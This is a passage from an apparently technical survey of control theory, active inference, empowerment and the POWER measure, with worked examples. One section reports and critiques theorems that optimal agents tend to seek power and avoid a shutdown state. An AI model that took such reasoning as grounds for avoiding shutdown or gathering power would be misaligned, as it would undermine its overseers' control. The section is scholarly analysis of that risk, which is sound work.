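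With many rounds ahead, the best strategy is to try the second action once and then keep using whichever of the first two is better. If the second action's reward is 2, the system loses nothing. If the reward is −2, the system is 3 worse off than if it had known the reward in advance, so the average loss is 1.5.

Control as inference gives the second action a value of 0, its average reward. With 100 actions and the stated rewards, a soft-optimal policy tries this action about once in 270 rounds, even though it has a 1/2 probability of being the best one. The method's "probability of optimality" therefore differs from the probability that a well-informed observer would give. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the method's average loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions, even with the best setting of its parameter.

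Thompson sampling, an old method, loses only 2 on average. Before each round, it draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs and does what would be best in that world. K-learning, a modified form of control as inference, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and loses at most 2.2.

The difference was also large in a harder test called DeepSea, a square grid in which only one sequence of moves reaches the reward. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, but the standard method did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that the standard method often performs very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck.

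*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) goes back to the true probability that an action is optimal, given what the system has observed. A policy based on this probability explores efficiently, but computing it is usually impractical, so the paper develops an approximation that still guarantees efficient exploration.

### Goals rewritten as beliefs

If we can turn costs into probabilities, we can also describe a goal as a belief. We can describe the walker that steps up with probability 4/5 as an optimal KL controller whose default is a fair coin and whose cost is its final distance from +3. We can also describe it as a biased coin with no goal. The two descriptions agree on the probability of every path, so we can't tell which is right by watching the walker unless we also know its default.

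Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, treats goals as beliefs from the start. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, argue that we can explain adaptive behaviour without reward or utility. An animal survives only in a limited range of states, so it has to avoid sensations that would be surprising for an animal of its kind. The surprise of a sensation o is −log p(o), where p is the animal's model of the world. Since this is hard to calculate, the animal minimizes a quantity that is never smaller, called free energy:

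F = −log p(o) + D(q‖p(·|o)).

Here q is the animal's current belief about the causes of its sensations, and p(·|o) is what it ought to believe given the sensation o. Perception lowers free energy by improving q, and action lowers it by changing o. An animal that expects to be warm can therefore satisfy the expectation by moving into the sun.

In one simulation, the agent expected to move along a complicated looping path, although everything left alone in its environment came to rest. Its actions made the expectation come true, and it kept to the path when an outside force pushed it. With its actions switched off, the force pushed it around. Friston and colleagues also solved the mountain car, a standard control problem, by specifying where the car expected to be instead of giving it a reward.

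People new to the theory often object that staying in a dark room would be the least surprising thing to do. Friston and colleagues reply that this fairly describes going to bed, but that the animal can't stay there forever because it will eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, which is surprising. But hunger and thirst are surprising only to an animal whose model predicts that it will be fed and watered, so the reply depends on the model already containing the animal's needs.

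Such a model is formally very close to a utility function, as Wentworth showed with his coding argument. It can fit any behaviour just as easily, since we can describe a rock as expecting to lie still.

A belief that works as a goal differs from an ordinary belief in how it responds to evidence. When a prediction fails, the agent can either revise the prediction or change the world. The agent in the simulation changed the world because its makers had given it very high confidence in the predicted motion. With less confidence, it would have learned that things in its environment come to rest. This suggests that we can distinguish the two kinds of belief by showing the system that its prediction is false and seeing whether it revises the prediction or changes the world. The test requires access to what the system predicts, which we don't have if we can only watch its behaviour.

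Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues (2020) find in *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two approaches differ mainly in where they encode value. Control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds optimality variables to it. Active inference builds preferences into the model itself, so the model overestimates the probability of preferred outcomes. Control as inference is more convenient for reading a goal off a system's internals, because it keeps the goal separate from the model of the world.

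Active inference also usually scores an action by roughly the expected log-probability of its outcome under the agent's preferences, plus the amount the agent expects to learn. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), summarizes a related paper in which Millidge and co-authors concluded that the learning term doesn't follow from minimizing free energy, since the natural extension of free energy to future events discourages exploration. They proposed a different objective that keeps the term and has a clearer justification.

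Giving an agent credit for information can make it explore too little or too much, because the credit can differ from the information's value. In the example with the unknown action, trying that action is worthwhile whenever more than three rounds remain. An agent that looks one step ahead and treats rewards as log-probabilities gives the unknown action a score of 0 for reward and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for what it would learn. The safe action scores 1, so the agent never explores, even with a thousand rounds to go. If we halve all the rewards, the safe action scores 0.5, and the agent explores even in the last round, when it can no longer use what it learns. Planning over more steps would fix the failure to explore, but the agent would still explore in the last round.

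*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) makes the stronger claim that any behaviour meeting certain physical assumptions about how organisms interact with the world can be described as reducing both risk and ambiguity. This result is useful for comparing models, but because the description fits all these systems, we can't use it to identify which of them optimize strongly. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* proposes a score, the distance between a system's reward function and an ideal mixture of curiosity and empowerment, though by its own account its definition of agency rests on rather weak formal grounds.

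*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their own past actions with agents that have to infer them from what they observe. In two navigation tasks, the agents that had to infer their actions performed about as well as those that knew them, despite this considerable disadvantage.

### When estimation and planning come apart

Engineers often build a controller in two parts: an estimator that works out the state, and a planner that acts as though the estimate were exact. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, reviews the standard case in which this is optimal. The dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, the noise follows a bell curve, and the controller remembers everything it has seen and done. This result is the separation principle, and it has a short proof:

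1. Write the state as the estimate plus an error. The controller knows its own action, so the action moves the state and the estimate by the same amount. The error stays the same whatever the controller does.
2. The error of the best estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate. The expected squared state is therefore the expected squared estimate plus the variance of the error.
3. The controller can't affect the variance of the error, so it only has to control the estimate. That is the regulator's original problem, with the same gain.

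With every coefficient equal to 1, a controller that measures the state perfectly has an average cost of 1.618 per step. A controller that relies on the noisy sensor has an average cost of 2.236, although both use a gain of 0.618. The additional 0.618 in cost comes from the sensor noise. In such a system, we can tell how much of a poor result comes from bad estimation and how much from bad planning.

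The principle can fail even when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample with two controllers that act in turn. The state starts at a random point with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller measures the state exactly and can move it by u, at a cost of 0.04u². The second measures the resulting state with noise of standard deviation 1 and can move it at no cost. The final cost is the square of the state after both moves.

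If both controllers use linear rules, they can't get the average total below about 0.96. If the first controller instead moves every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5, this adds 0.40 to the average total. The second controller can then almost always tell which of the two points the state is at and bring it to 0, so the total stays at about 0.40. More elaborate rules reduce it to about 0.17.

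The first controller uses the state to send a message to the second. If the state starts at +1, the first controller pushes it to +5, away from the target of 0, because the second controller can read that value more easily. The first controller would seem to be working against the goal if we judged it by its own progress toward 0. The example depends on the second controller not knowing what the first one observed. A single controller that forgets its earlier observations would face the same problem.

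Separation can also fail for a single controller with a perfect memory, if its actions affect how much it learns. Suppose an object is at distance 1 from its target, and the controller can push it twice. The only cost is the final squared distance. The controls are wired backwards with probability 1/2, so on average a push has no effect. A planner that treats this average as the truth has no reason to push. If it doesn't push, it never learns how the controls are wired and ends with a cost of 1. A better controller gives a tiny push, sees which way the object moves, and then pushes it to the target, for a cost of 0.

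Control theorists call this dual control, because an action both steers the system and gathers information. The name is unrelated to Kalman's duality. In principle, a controller can account for both effects by treating its own beliefs as part of the state and solving the Bellman equation for the enlarged problem, but there are usually too many possible beliefs to do this in practice, so people use methods such as Thompson sampling instead.

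Half the time, the tiny push moves the object away from the target. An observer who knows how the controls are wired would count that as a small mistake. If we compute the cost-to-go from the controller's beliefs instead, the push is the best move available, with no expected loss.

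## Controllability and how much an agent could bring about

The controller with the unknown wiring could always reach its target once it had learned which way to push. In other systems, no sequence of actions leads to the target, however much the controller knows. Control theorists therefore ask whether the controller can reach a state before looking for the best way to reach it.

### Reaching every state

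A state is reachable from a starting point if some sequence of actions leads there. A system is controllable if every state is reachable from every other. Take a cart on a frictionless track, whose state consists of its position and velocity. At each step the position changes by the current velocity, and a push u, which can have any strength, changes the velocity by u. If the cart starts at rest at 0, two pushes u₀ and u₁ take it to

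position = u₀, velocity = u₀ + u₁.

We can reach any state in two steps by choosing the right pushes. Pushing by +1 and then by −1 reaches (1,0), which means position 1 and velocity 0. Doing nothing for one step and then pushing by +1 reaches (0,1).

Kalman's rank test extends this reasoning to any linear system. Write one step as x′ = Ax + Bu, where x lists the n state variables, the matrix A describes how they change on their own, and B describes the effect of a push. The last push moves the state in the direction B. The push before it moves the state in the direction AB, because the system's own motion has carried its effect along for one step. The system is controllable if

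B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B

include n independent directions. Earlier pushes never add a new one, because Aⁿ is always a combination of the lower powers of A. For the cart, B is (0,1) and AB is (1,1). These are independent, so the cart passes.

Suppose one joystick drives two identical carts. Each cart passes the test on its own, but the pair has four state variables and only two independent directions in which the joystick can move it. If the carts start with the same velocity, no push can change the distance between them. Someone who watched only one cart would miss this limit and conclude that the controller could reach any state.

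The rank test gives a yes or a no. To measure how hard a state is to reach, let the energy of a sequence of pushes be the sum of their squares. Let M be the matrix with columns B, AB and so on, and list the pushes u from last to first, so that a cart starting at rest at 0 ends at Mu. The controllability Gramian is W = MMᵀ, and the least energy needed to reach x is

xᵀW⁻¹x.

The pushes u* = MᵀW⁻¹x have this energy, and they reach x because Mu* = WW⁻¹x = x. Any other pushes that reach x equal u* plus some pushes d with no net effect, so Md = 0. This makes d perpendicular to u*, so adding d can only add energy.

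For the cart with two steps, the formula gives 2 × position² − 2 × position × velocity + velocity². Reaching (1,0) takes 2 units of energy, and reaching (0,1) takes 1. With a third step, the energy needed to reach (1,0) falls to 0.5, because the cart can start with half a push, coast, and brake with half a push. For the two carts on one joystick, W has no inverse, and no amount of energy will separate them.

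If the default pushes are random noise, this energy is proportional to the control cost in bits, as in path integral control.

### Reliable control

When results are uncertain, it isn't enough that some action might lead to the target. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treat control as communication, with the action C as the message and the next state X′ as the signal that arrives. They call a system perfectly controllable at x if, for every target x′, some action leads from x to x′ with probability 1. They prove that this is true exactly when there is a way of choosing actions at random for which

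p(x′|x) > 0 for every x′, and H(X′|x,C) = 0.

In words, every state is a possible result, and the action determines which one occurs. If every target state has an action that is certain to reach it, choosing at random among those actions meets both conditions. Conversely, if both conditions hold, then for any state x′ some action sometimes leads to it, and since the action determines the result, that action always leads to x′.

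Touchette and Lloyd call H(X′|x,C) the control loss. They measure the degree of control by the mutual information I(X′;C|x), which is the entropy of the result minus the control loss. Suppose a gust of wind decides the walker's first step, and the walker has to choose the other two without seeing the first. Whatever it chooses, two endpoints remain equally likely, so the control loss is 1 bit. If it chooses two steps right half the time and two steps left the other half, all four endpoints are equally likely, so the entropy of the result is 2 bits and the degree of control is 1 bit.

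### Empowerment

The degree of control depends on how the controller happens to choose. A walker that always steps right has a degree of control of 0, although it could have gone elsewhere. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure without this dependence, which takes the maximum over all ways of choosing. They called it empowerment:

E(x) = max I(A; Xₙ | x),

where A is a sequence of n actions, Xₙ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions for A. Information theorists call such a maximum a channel capacity. In the original definition, Xₙ is what the agent's sensors register, so influence that the agent can't perceive doesn't count.

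In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one even if they have no bottle to open, because the option seems worth something. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. The walker can reach four endpoints, so its empowerment is 2 bits.

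The distribution that achieves the maximum only serves to score the state. Salge and colleagues stress that an agent with high empowerment could affect its world but need not do so. They also note that knowing more about the situation can only raise average empowerment. The walker that has to plan without seeing the gust has an empowerment of 1 bit. If it sees the gust before choosing, it can reach three endpoints whichever way the wind blew, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

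For continuous states we also need noise and a limit on energy. Without noise, the exact position of the cart could carry unlimited information, since a real number has infinitely many digits. Suppose we observe the cart's final position and velocity with independent noise of variance 1, and limit the average energy of the pushes to P. The channel then splits into separate channels, one for each eigenvector of the Gramian:

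E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + λᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ = P.

Here λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the Gramian and Pᵢ is the energy spent in the direction of its eigenvector. Each λᵢ is the square of a singular value of M, but Salge and colleagues print the singular value without squaring it in this formula, which appears to be a slip.

For the cart with two steps, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38. In the easy direction the cart finishes moving away from its starting point, and in the hard direction it finishes moving back toward it. The least energy needed to get one unit from the origin is 1/λ, which is 0.38 in the easy direction and 2.62 in the hard one. If P is 1, the best plan spends all the energy in the easy direction, and the empowerment is 0.93 bits. If P is 4, the best plan uses both directions, and the empowerment rises to 1.81 bits.

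*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) solves the same problem for controllers that act continuously. In its example, empowerment stops growing as the horizon lengthens, because the effects of old pushes fade. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the calculation to several agents that affect one another.

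Despite this link to the Gramian, a system can have high empowerment without being controllable. If we observe both carts driven by the joystick, each with its own noise, an energy of 1 gives an empowerment of 1.32 bits, compared with 0.93 for a single cart. The second cart provides another noisy reading of the same pushes, though it adds no freedom of movement.

Empowerment also depends on how finely we distinguish states. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and we round its position to the nearest whole number. It then appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a small move from 1.5 can change the rounded position.

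An agent can use empowerment to choose its actions without any other goal. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, show that empowerment is high where small actions make a large difference to later states. Their controller balanced a pendulum upright by moving toward states with higher empowerment. But as Salge and colleagues point out, such a controller won't seek a goal state that offers few options.

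### Why the walker scores 2 bits on one measure and 3 on another

The walker's empowerment is 2 bits, but ending at +3 scored 3 bits of optimization power. The two differ because optimization power depends on the default, which isn't part of the definition of empowerment.

The redundancy-capacity theorem connects the two:

capacity = min over q of max over a of D(p(·|a)‖q).

Here p(·|a) is the distribution of endpoints that results from the actions a, and q is a default distribution of endpoints. For each q, we find the actions whose endpoint distribution diverges most from q. The capacity is the smallest value of this largest divergence over all choices of q.

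With the fair-coin default, reaching +3 or −3 has a divergence of 3 bits and reaching +1 or −1 has a divergence of 1.42 bits, so the worst case is 3 bits. If the default makes all four endpoints equally likely, each has a divergence of 2 bits. No default has a lower worst case, because at least one of the four endpoints must have a probability of 1/4 or less, and the walker can reach that endpoint with a divergence of at least 2 bits.

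The proof has three steps:

1. Choose any default q and any probabilities p(a) for the actions. The average of D(p(·|a)‖q) equals I(A;X) + D(p̄‖q), where p̄ is the resulting distribution of endpoints.
2. The largest divergence is at least the average, and D(p̄‖q) is never negative. The largest divergence is therefore at least I(A;X). This holds for every choice of p(a), so the largest divergence is at least the capacity.
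3. Now let p(a) be the choice that achieves the capacity, and let q be p̄. If some action had a divergence above the capacity, choosing it slightly more often would raise the mutual information, which is already at its maximum. The largest divergence is therefore exactly the capacity.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the usual algorithm for computing empowerment, works the same way. It compares each action's results with the current average and raises the probability of actions that diverge more, until no single action diverges the most. To compute an agent's empowerment, we therefore need to know which actions are available to it, but we don't need to imagine the world without it.

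### Limits on changing the policy

Empowerment treats every policy as equally available. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) instead limits how much an agent can change its policy at each step. It groups policies that are equally good for the agent's goal and calls each group a telic state. The grouping is telic-controllable if the agent can reach every telic state from its default policy in a finite number of steps, each changing the policy by a KL divergence of at most δ.

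Suppose the walker can change its policy by at most 1 bit at a time and wants to always end at +3. A single change to that policy would take 3 bits. But the walker can first raise the probability of +3 from 1/8 to 1/2, which takes 0.60 bits, and then from 1/2 to 1, which takes 1 bit. With enough changes, a walker could reach this policy under any positive limit, so the limit matters only if the number of changes is also limited.

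In an example from Amir and colleagues, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by default. Its goal is to finish within one unit of +2 and avoid finishing within one unit of −2. It can tell the two outcomes apart only if their probabilities differ by at least 10 percentage points. They report that a limit of 1 bit per step is enough until the target moves from +2 to +2.5. They address this by inserting an intermediate group of policies.

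These numbers don't follow from the formula in the paper. A policy whose steps have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5 departs from the default by only 0.47 bits per step. It favours the target by 21 points before the move and 22 points after it, so the original target group stays within reach.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) further develops the idea of grouping by goals. If you only want to get to the park, all routes there belong in one group, but if you also want coffee on the way, you have to separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't.

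### POWER

A large number of options is not much use if they are all bad. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, therefore measure how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals. If we draw a reward function R at random, then

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best discounted total reward attainable from s under R, and γ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

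One of their examples compares three states, with the reward of every state drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1:

- If the agent can never leave its state, it gets the same reward forever. The average is 1/2, so the POWER is 1/2.
- If the agent can stay or move to a second state and remain there, it gets the better of two rewards. The POWER is 2/3.
- If the agent can visit a second state but has to come straight back, it can enjoy a better reward there only every other step. The POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

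We can also compute the walker's POWER. Suppose it stays at its endpoint forever, the endpoints' rewards are drawn in the same way, and γ is close to 1. If the walker can reach k endpoints, its POWER is about k/(k+1), the average value of the best of k draws.

| Steps left | Endpoints in reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
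| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both measures fall with every step, but they don't always agree. Turner and colleagues describe two environments with the same number of reachable states at every horizon, and so the same empowerment. In one, the agent's first choice restricts its later ones, while in the other it can choose independently each time. For most reward functions, the agent has more POWER in the second environment. They acknowledge that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might also distinguish the two.

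### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues used POWER to study an old worry that capable AI systems would seek power whatever their goals. In a simple example, an agent can go left to reach one final state or right to choose between two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states, and going right is optimal in four of them.

The general argument relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the reward of the left state with that of one of the right states makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. The theorems extend this to larger environments if the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. In these theorems, "most" means most of the ways of assigning a given set of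 rewards to the states.

According to the theorems, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to end up in larger sets of final states or cycles. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and the agent could instead end up in any of several other final states or cycles, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal for Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, even if those functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

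The definition of POWER does not imply that optimal agents seek it. In a counterexample from the same paper, one road leads to a place with a POWER of 3/4 and access to three final states. Another leads to a place with a POWER of 2/3 and access to only two of those three. The first road is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the best final state is the one only it reaches.

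POWER can be criticized for depending on the choice of reward functions. If every reward function considered favours the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. The theorems avoid relying on one distribution by considering all ways of reassigning its rewards. But counting these equally is also an assumption, since designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but a count of reward functions doesn't measure how often designers will fail.

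Another problem is that trained agents are rarely optimal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent would actually follow for each goal. Their example has five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find among an enormous number of actions. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that can find the three easy states has 3/4, and an optimal one has 5/6.

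The swapping argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as swapping the rewards swaps their choices. Turner and Tadepalli generalized the theorems this way in 2022. It is less clear that training produces such agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize. The paper also says that researchers have measured power-seeking in small simulated worlds, but that nobody knows whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

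Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments support a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses Thorstad's criticism and defends a more modest claim. It argues that the idea contains an important element of truth, but will probably predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. This condition makes sense because an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, so whatever its goal, its only reason not to seek such power would be the cost or delay of getting it.

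### Having options and using them

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as "a measure of possibility, not actual reward". For example, a walker has all its options before it moves, when it has achieved nothing, and has none left once it reaches +3.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how possibility and success are related. They consider a person who has one of several equally likely goals and acts through an interface that an AI assistant controls. An observer sees what happens but doesn't know the goal. If no outcome satisfies two goals, then

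a floor based on success rates ≤ what the outcome reveals about the goal ≤ empowerment.

The lower bound holds because an observer can guess the goal from the outcome if people usually get what they want. The upper bound holds because the goal affects the outcome only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than the actions could transmit. For example, suppose there are two goals, and the person attains the intended one 90% of the time and neither goal the rest of the time. The lower bound is then 0.53 bits, and the outcome reveals 0.9 bits.

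High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can reach its goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps. The first interface blocks all the goals but provides seven irrelevant switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices, so the empowerment over three steps is 9 bits. The second interface lets the person reach any one goal at any one of the three steps, or none. This allows 13 histories, so the empowerment is only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the first interface, even though it blocks every goal.

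An outcome that reveals the person's goal doesn't guarantee success either. If we swap the effects of the two attempts in the interface with two goals, the outcome still provides 0.9 bits of information about the goal, but the person never attains it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions that could lead to five outcomes, each a possible goal. The average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which the outcome revealed 0.497 bits about the goal, and the floor was 0.274 bits. The state with the highest empowerment was also the one where the outcome revealed the most about the goal in only 58% of environments, even though these environments had no irrelevant switches or rewiring.

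Researchers have begun to apply such measures to AI agents built on language models. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure what they call effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's current action and a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. This measure uses the agent's own policy instead of the best possible distribution of actions, so it isn't a capacity.

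The states are available only as text, and many sentences can describe the same state. The method therefore turns the text into lists of numbers and trains a network to distinguish the true later observation from observations in other runs. The network does this once when given the action and once without it, and the average difference between its scores estimates the information the action carries about the later observation.

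Song and colleagues tested the method on 800 runs in two simple settings. GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in the way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with four disks. The estimates closely followed directly computed values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Effective empowerment was very low when fixed boxes trapped the agent in two squares, higher when it had a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes. When they made the tasks harder, the agents' average reward fell, and so did effective empowerment relative to its theoretical maximum. Effective empowerment also correlated strongly with performance in web-browsing and tool-use tasks.

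They propose effective empowerment as a measure of general capability that doesn't require a list of goals. But in the grid and the puzzle, the goal varied from run to run, so an agent that pursued it successfully would take different actions in the same state. Much of the score could therefore reflect how clearly the agent's actions depended on its goal, which is closer to what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation than to the range of options it had. An agent that pursued a single goal and always took the same action in the same state would score 0, however many options it had and however well it performed.

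## How much a controller must know about what it controls

A walker that starts at 0 and wants to reach +3 never has to look where it is, but if it wants to reach +1 after a gust of wind, seeing the gust doubles its chance of success. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller has about a system lets it remove at most one additional bit of the system's entropy, beyond what it could remove without observing the system.

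### Trading information for entropy

Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, C the action, and X′ the state afterwards. An open-loop controller has no information about X, so I(X;C) is 0. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where the baseline B is the largest entropy reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve from any starting distribution.

The original proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed physical system, whose total entropy stays constant. In 2004, Touchette and Lloyd gave a second proof that needs no physics:

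1. Consider only the occasions on which the controller picks a particular action c. On those occasions the state has the distribution p(x|c). An open-loop controller that always picks c would get the same results from that starting distribution, so the entropy falls by at most B.
2. Averaging over the actions gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B.
3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
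4. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|C), and the last two terms are I(X;C).

The smallest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. If the controller can't see the bit, neither action reduces its entropy, because flipping a fair bit gives another fair bit. Flipping doesn't reduce the entropy of a biased bit either, so B is 0. A controller that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1. The bit then always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is right three times out of four, the bit ends at 0 three times out of four. Its entropy falls by 0.19 bits, which equals the information the sensor provides.

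A controller can also waste information. Suppose the state is a normally distributed number with variance 1, and the sensor adds normally distributed noise with variance 1. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the state. If the controller subtracts the full reading from the state, the sensor's noise replaces the original state, and the entropy doesn't fall because both have the same variance. If it subtracts half the reading, which is the best estimate of the state, the entropy falls by half a bit.

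The theorem covers a single action. Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that when a controller acts repeatedly, only new information counts. If the walker has already seen the gust clearly, a second look doesn't help.

An unstable system keeps producing new uncertainty, so its controller must keep measuring the system's state. Suppose every available action doubles the distance between nearby states. To hold the state inside an interval, the controller must know it to within half the interval's width before each action, which takes a new bit at every step. Touchette and Lloyd simulated feedback control of a chaotic equation from about 10,000 different starting points. Once the controller started, the trajectories converged on the target exponentially fast. In a run where the controller later stopped, the instability returned at once.

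### Reading the theorem backwards

If a system's entropy falls by more than B, whatever is acting on it must have information about it. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, applies this inference to a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000; otherwise, it is the computer's string. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy.

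Suppose the player sees the first four bits and always guesses that the last one is 1. Half of these guesses are right. The output is 00000 in 17 of the 32 cases and a different string in each of the other 15, so its entropy is 2.83 bits, and the player has removed 2.17 of the original 5 bits. A player who sees nothing can remove at most 1 bit, which happens if the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111 and the player always guesses 11111. So an observer can conclude that the first player had at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually had 4.

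The observer can get a closer estimate by changing the game. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player is always right and the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, which shows that the player had at least 3 bits of information. If a wrong guess also makes the output a random string other than 00000, a player who sees nothing can no longer reduce the entropy, so the observer can infer the full 4 bits. To find out how much a system knows, we should therefore test it where acting blindly can't reduce the entropy.

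The theorem is about falls in entropy, which are not the same as optimization, so it does not show that optimization implies modelling. Take the walker that aims for +1 and has the unreliable sensor. Without the sensor, it reaches +1 at most half the time, and its endpoint has an entropy of 1 bit. With the sensor, it reaches +1 three times out of four and ends at −1 or +3 one time in eight each, for an entropy of 1.06 bits. The sensor makes the walker better at reaching its goal but raises the entropy of its endpoint, so the theorem does not imply that the walker has any information.

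A system can optimize strongly without any information about the state. The walker that starts at 0 and always steps right has 3 bits of optimization power, although it starts with no entropy to remove. Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones must detect the sound to produce its opposite.

A controller can have information about the state without having a model of the system. A player who sees all five bits and always enters the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information but never reduces the entropy. The controller that flips every 1 could be a single wire from the sensor to the switch. The theorem concerns how much a controller's actions reveal about the present state, not whether the controller has any information about how the system will respond.

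### How much one observation can unlock

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible, and conjectured that the answer is one. To make the question exact, Wentworth imagined giving an agent a random goal and letting it choose its action based on the goal and the observation. The number of bits of optimization is then the most information the outcome can carry about the goal. This is the same as empowerment, except that the agent chooses among rules for responding to the observation instead of among actions.

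Seeing the gust raises this number for the walker from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, just as it raises empowerment. One bit of observation therefore adds 0.58 bits of optimization.

A password-protected channel is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose an agent can send a million-bit message, but the message gets through only if the agent also enters a random 50-bit password. If the agent has to guess the password, it transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. If it sees the password, it transmits the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimization.

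This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because their baseline B covers every starting distribution. Suppose the right 50-bit password wipes a random million-bit file and resets the password, leaving every bit at 0. A controller that knows the password removes 1,000,050 bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. But B also covers the starting distribution in which the password is certain to be fifty ones, and there a blind controller that enters fifty ones removes a million bits. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of 1,000,000 + 50 bits, which is what the informed controller achieves.

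A baseline that used only the actual starting distribution would be more informative, but it would make the theorem false. In the version of the guessing game where a wrong guess produces a random string, suppose the computer picks one of just four strings. A player who sees the string reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 0. A blind player's best option is to guess one of the four, which is wrong three times out of four and raises the entropy of the output to 4.53 bits. The 2 bits of information therefore make a difference of 4.53 bits, more than the theorem would allow.

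Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't help either. B would then be the largest gain in utility that any action can produce from any state. No controller can exceed that gain on average, however much it knows, so the inequality would hold even without the information term, and we would learn nothing about information from it.

A limit of one bit per bit does hold for the probability of reaching a fixed goal: each yes-or-no observation can at most double it. Suppose an observation has k possible values, and a controller that sees it succeeds with probability s. A blind controller can guess the value uniformly at random and act as if the guess were right. The guess is right with probability 1/k whatever the true value is, so the blind controller succeeds with probability at least s/k. For a yes-or-no observation, k is 2, so seeing it can at most double the chance of success. Fifty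 such observations can raise that chance from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1.

This limit depends on the number of possible readings, not on their mutual information with the state. The walker's unreliable sensor provides only 0.19 bits of mutual information, but it raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 0.58 bits.

### Information needed to reach a goal

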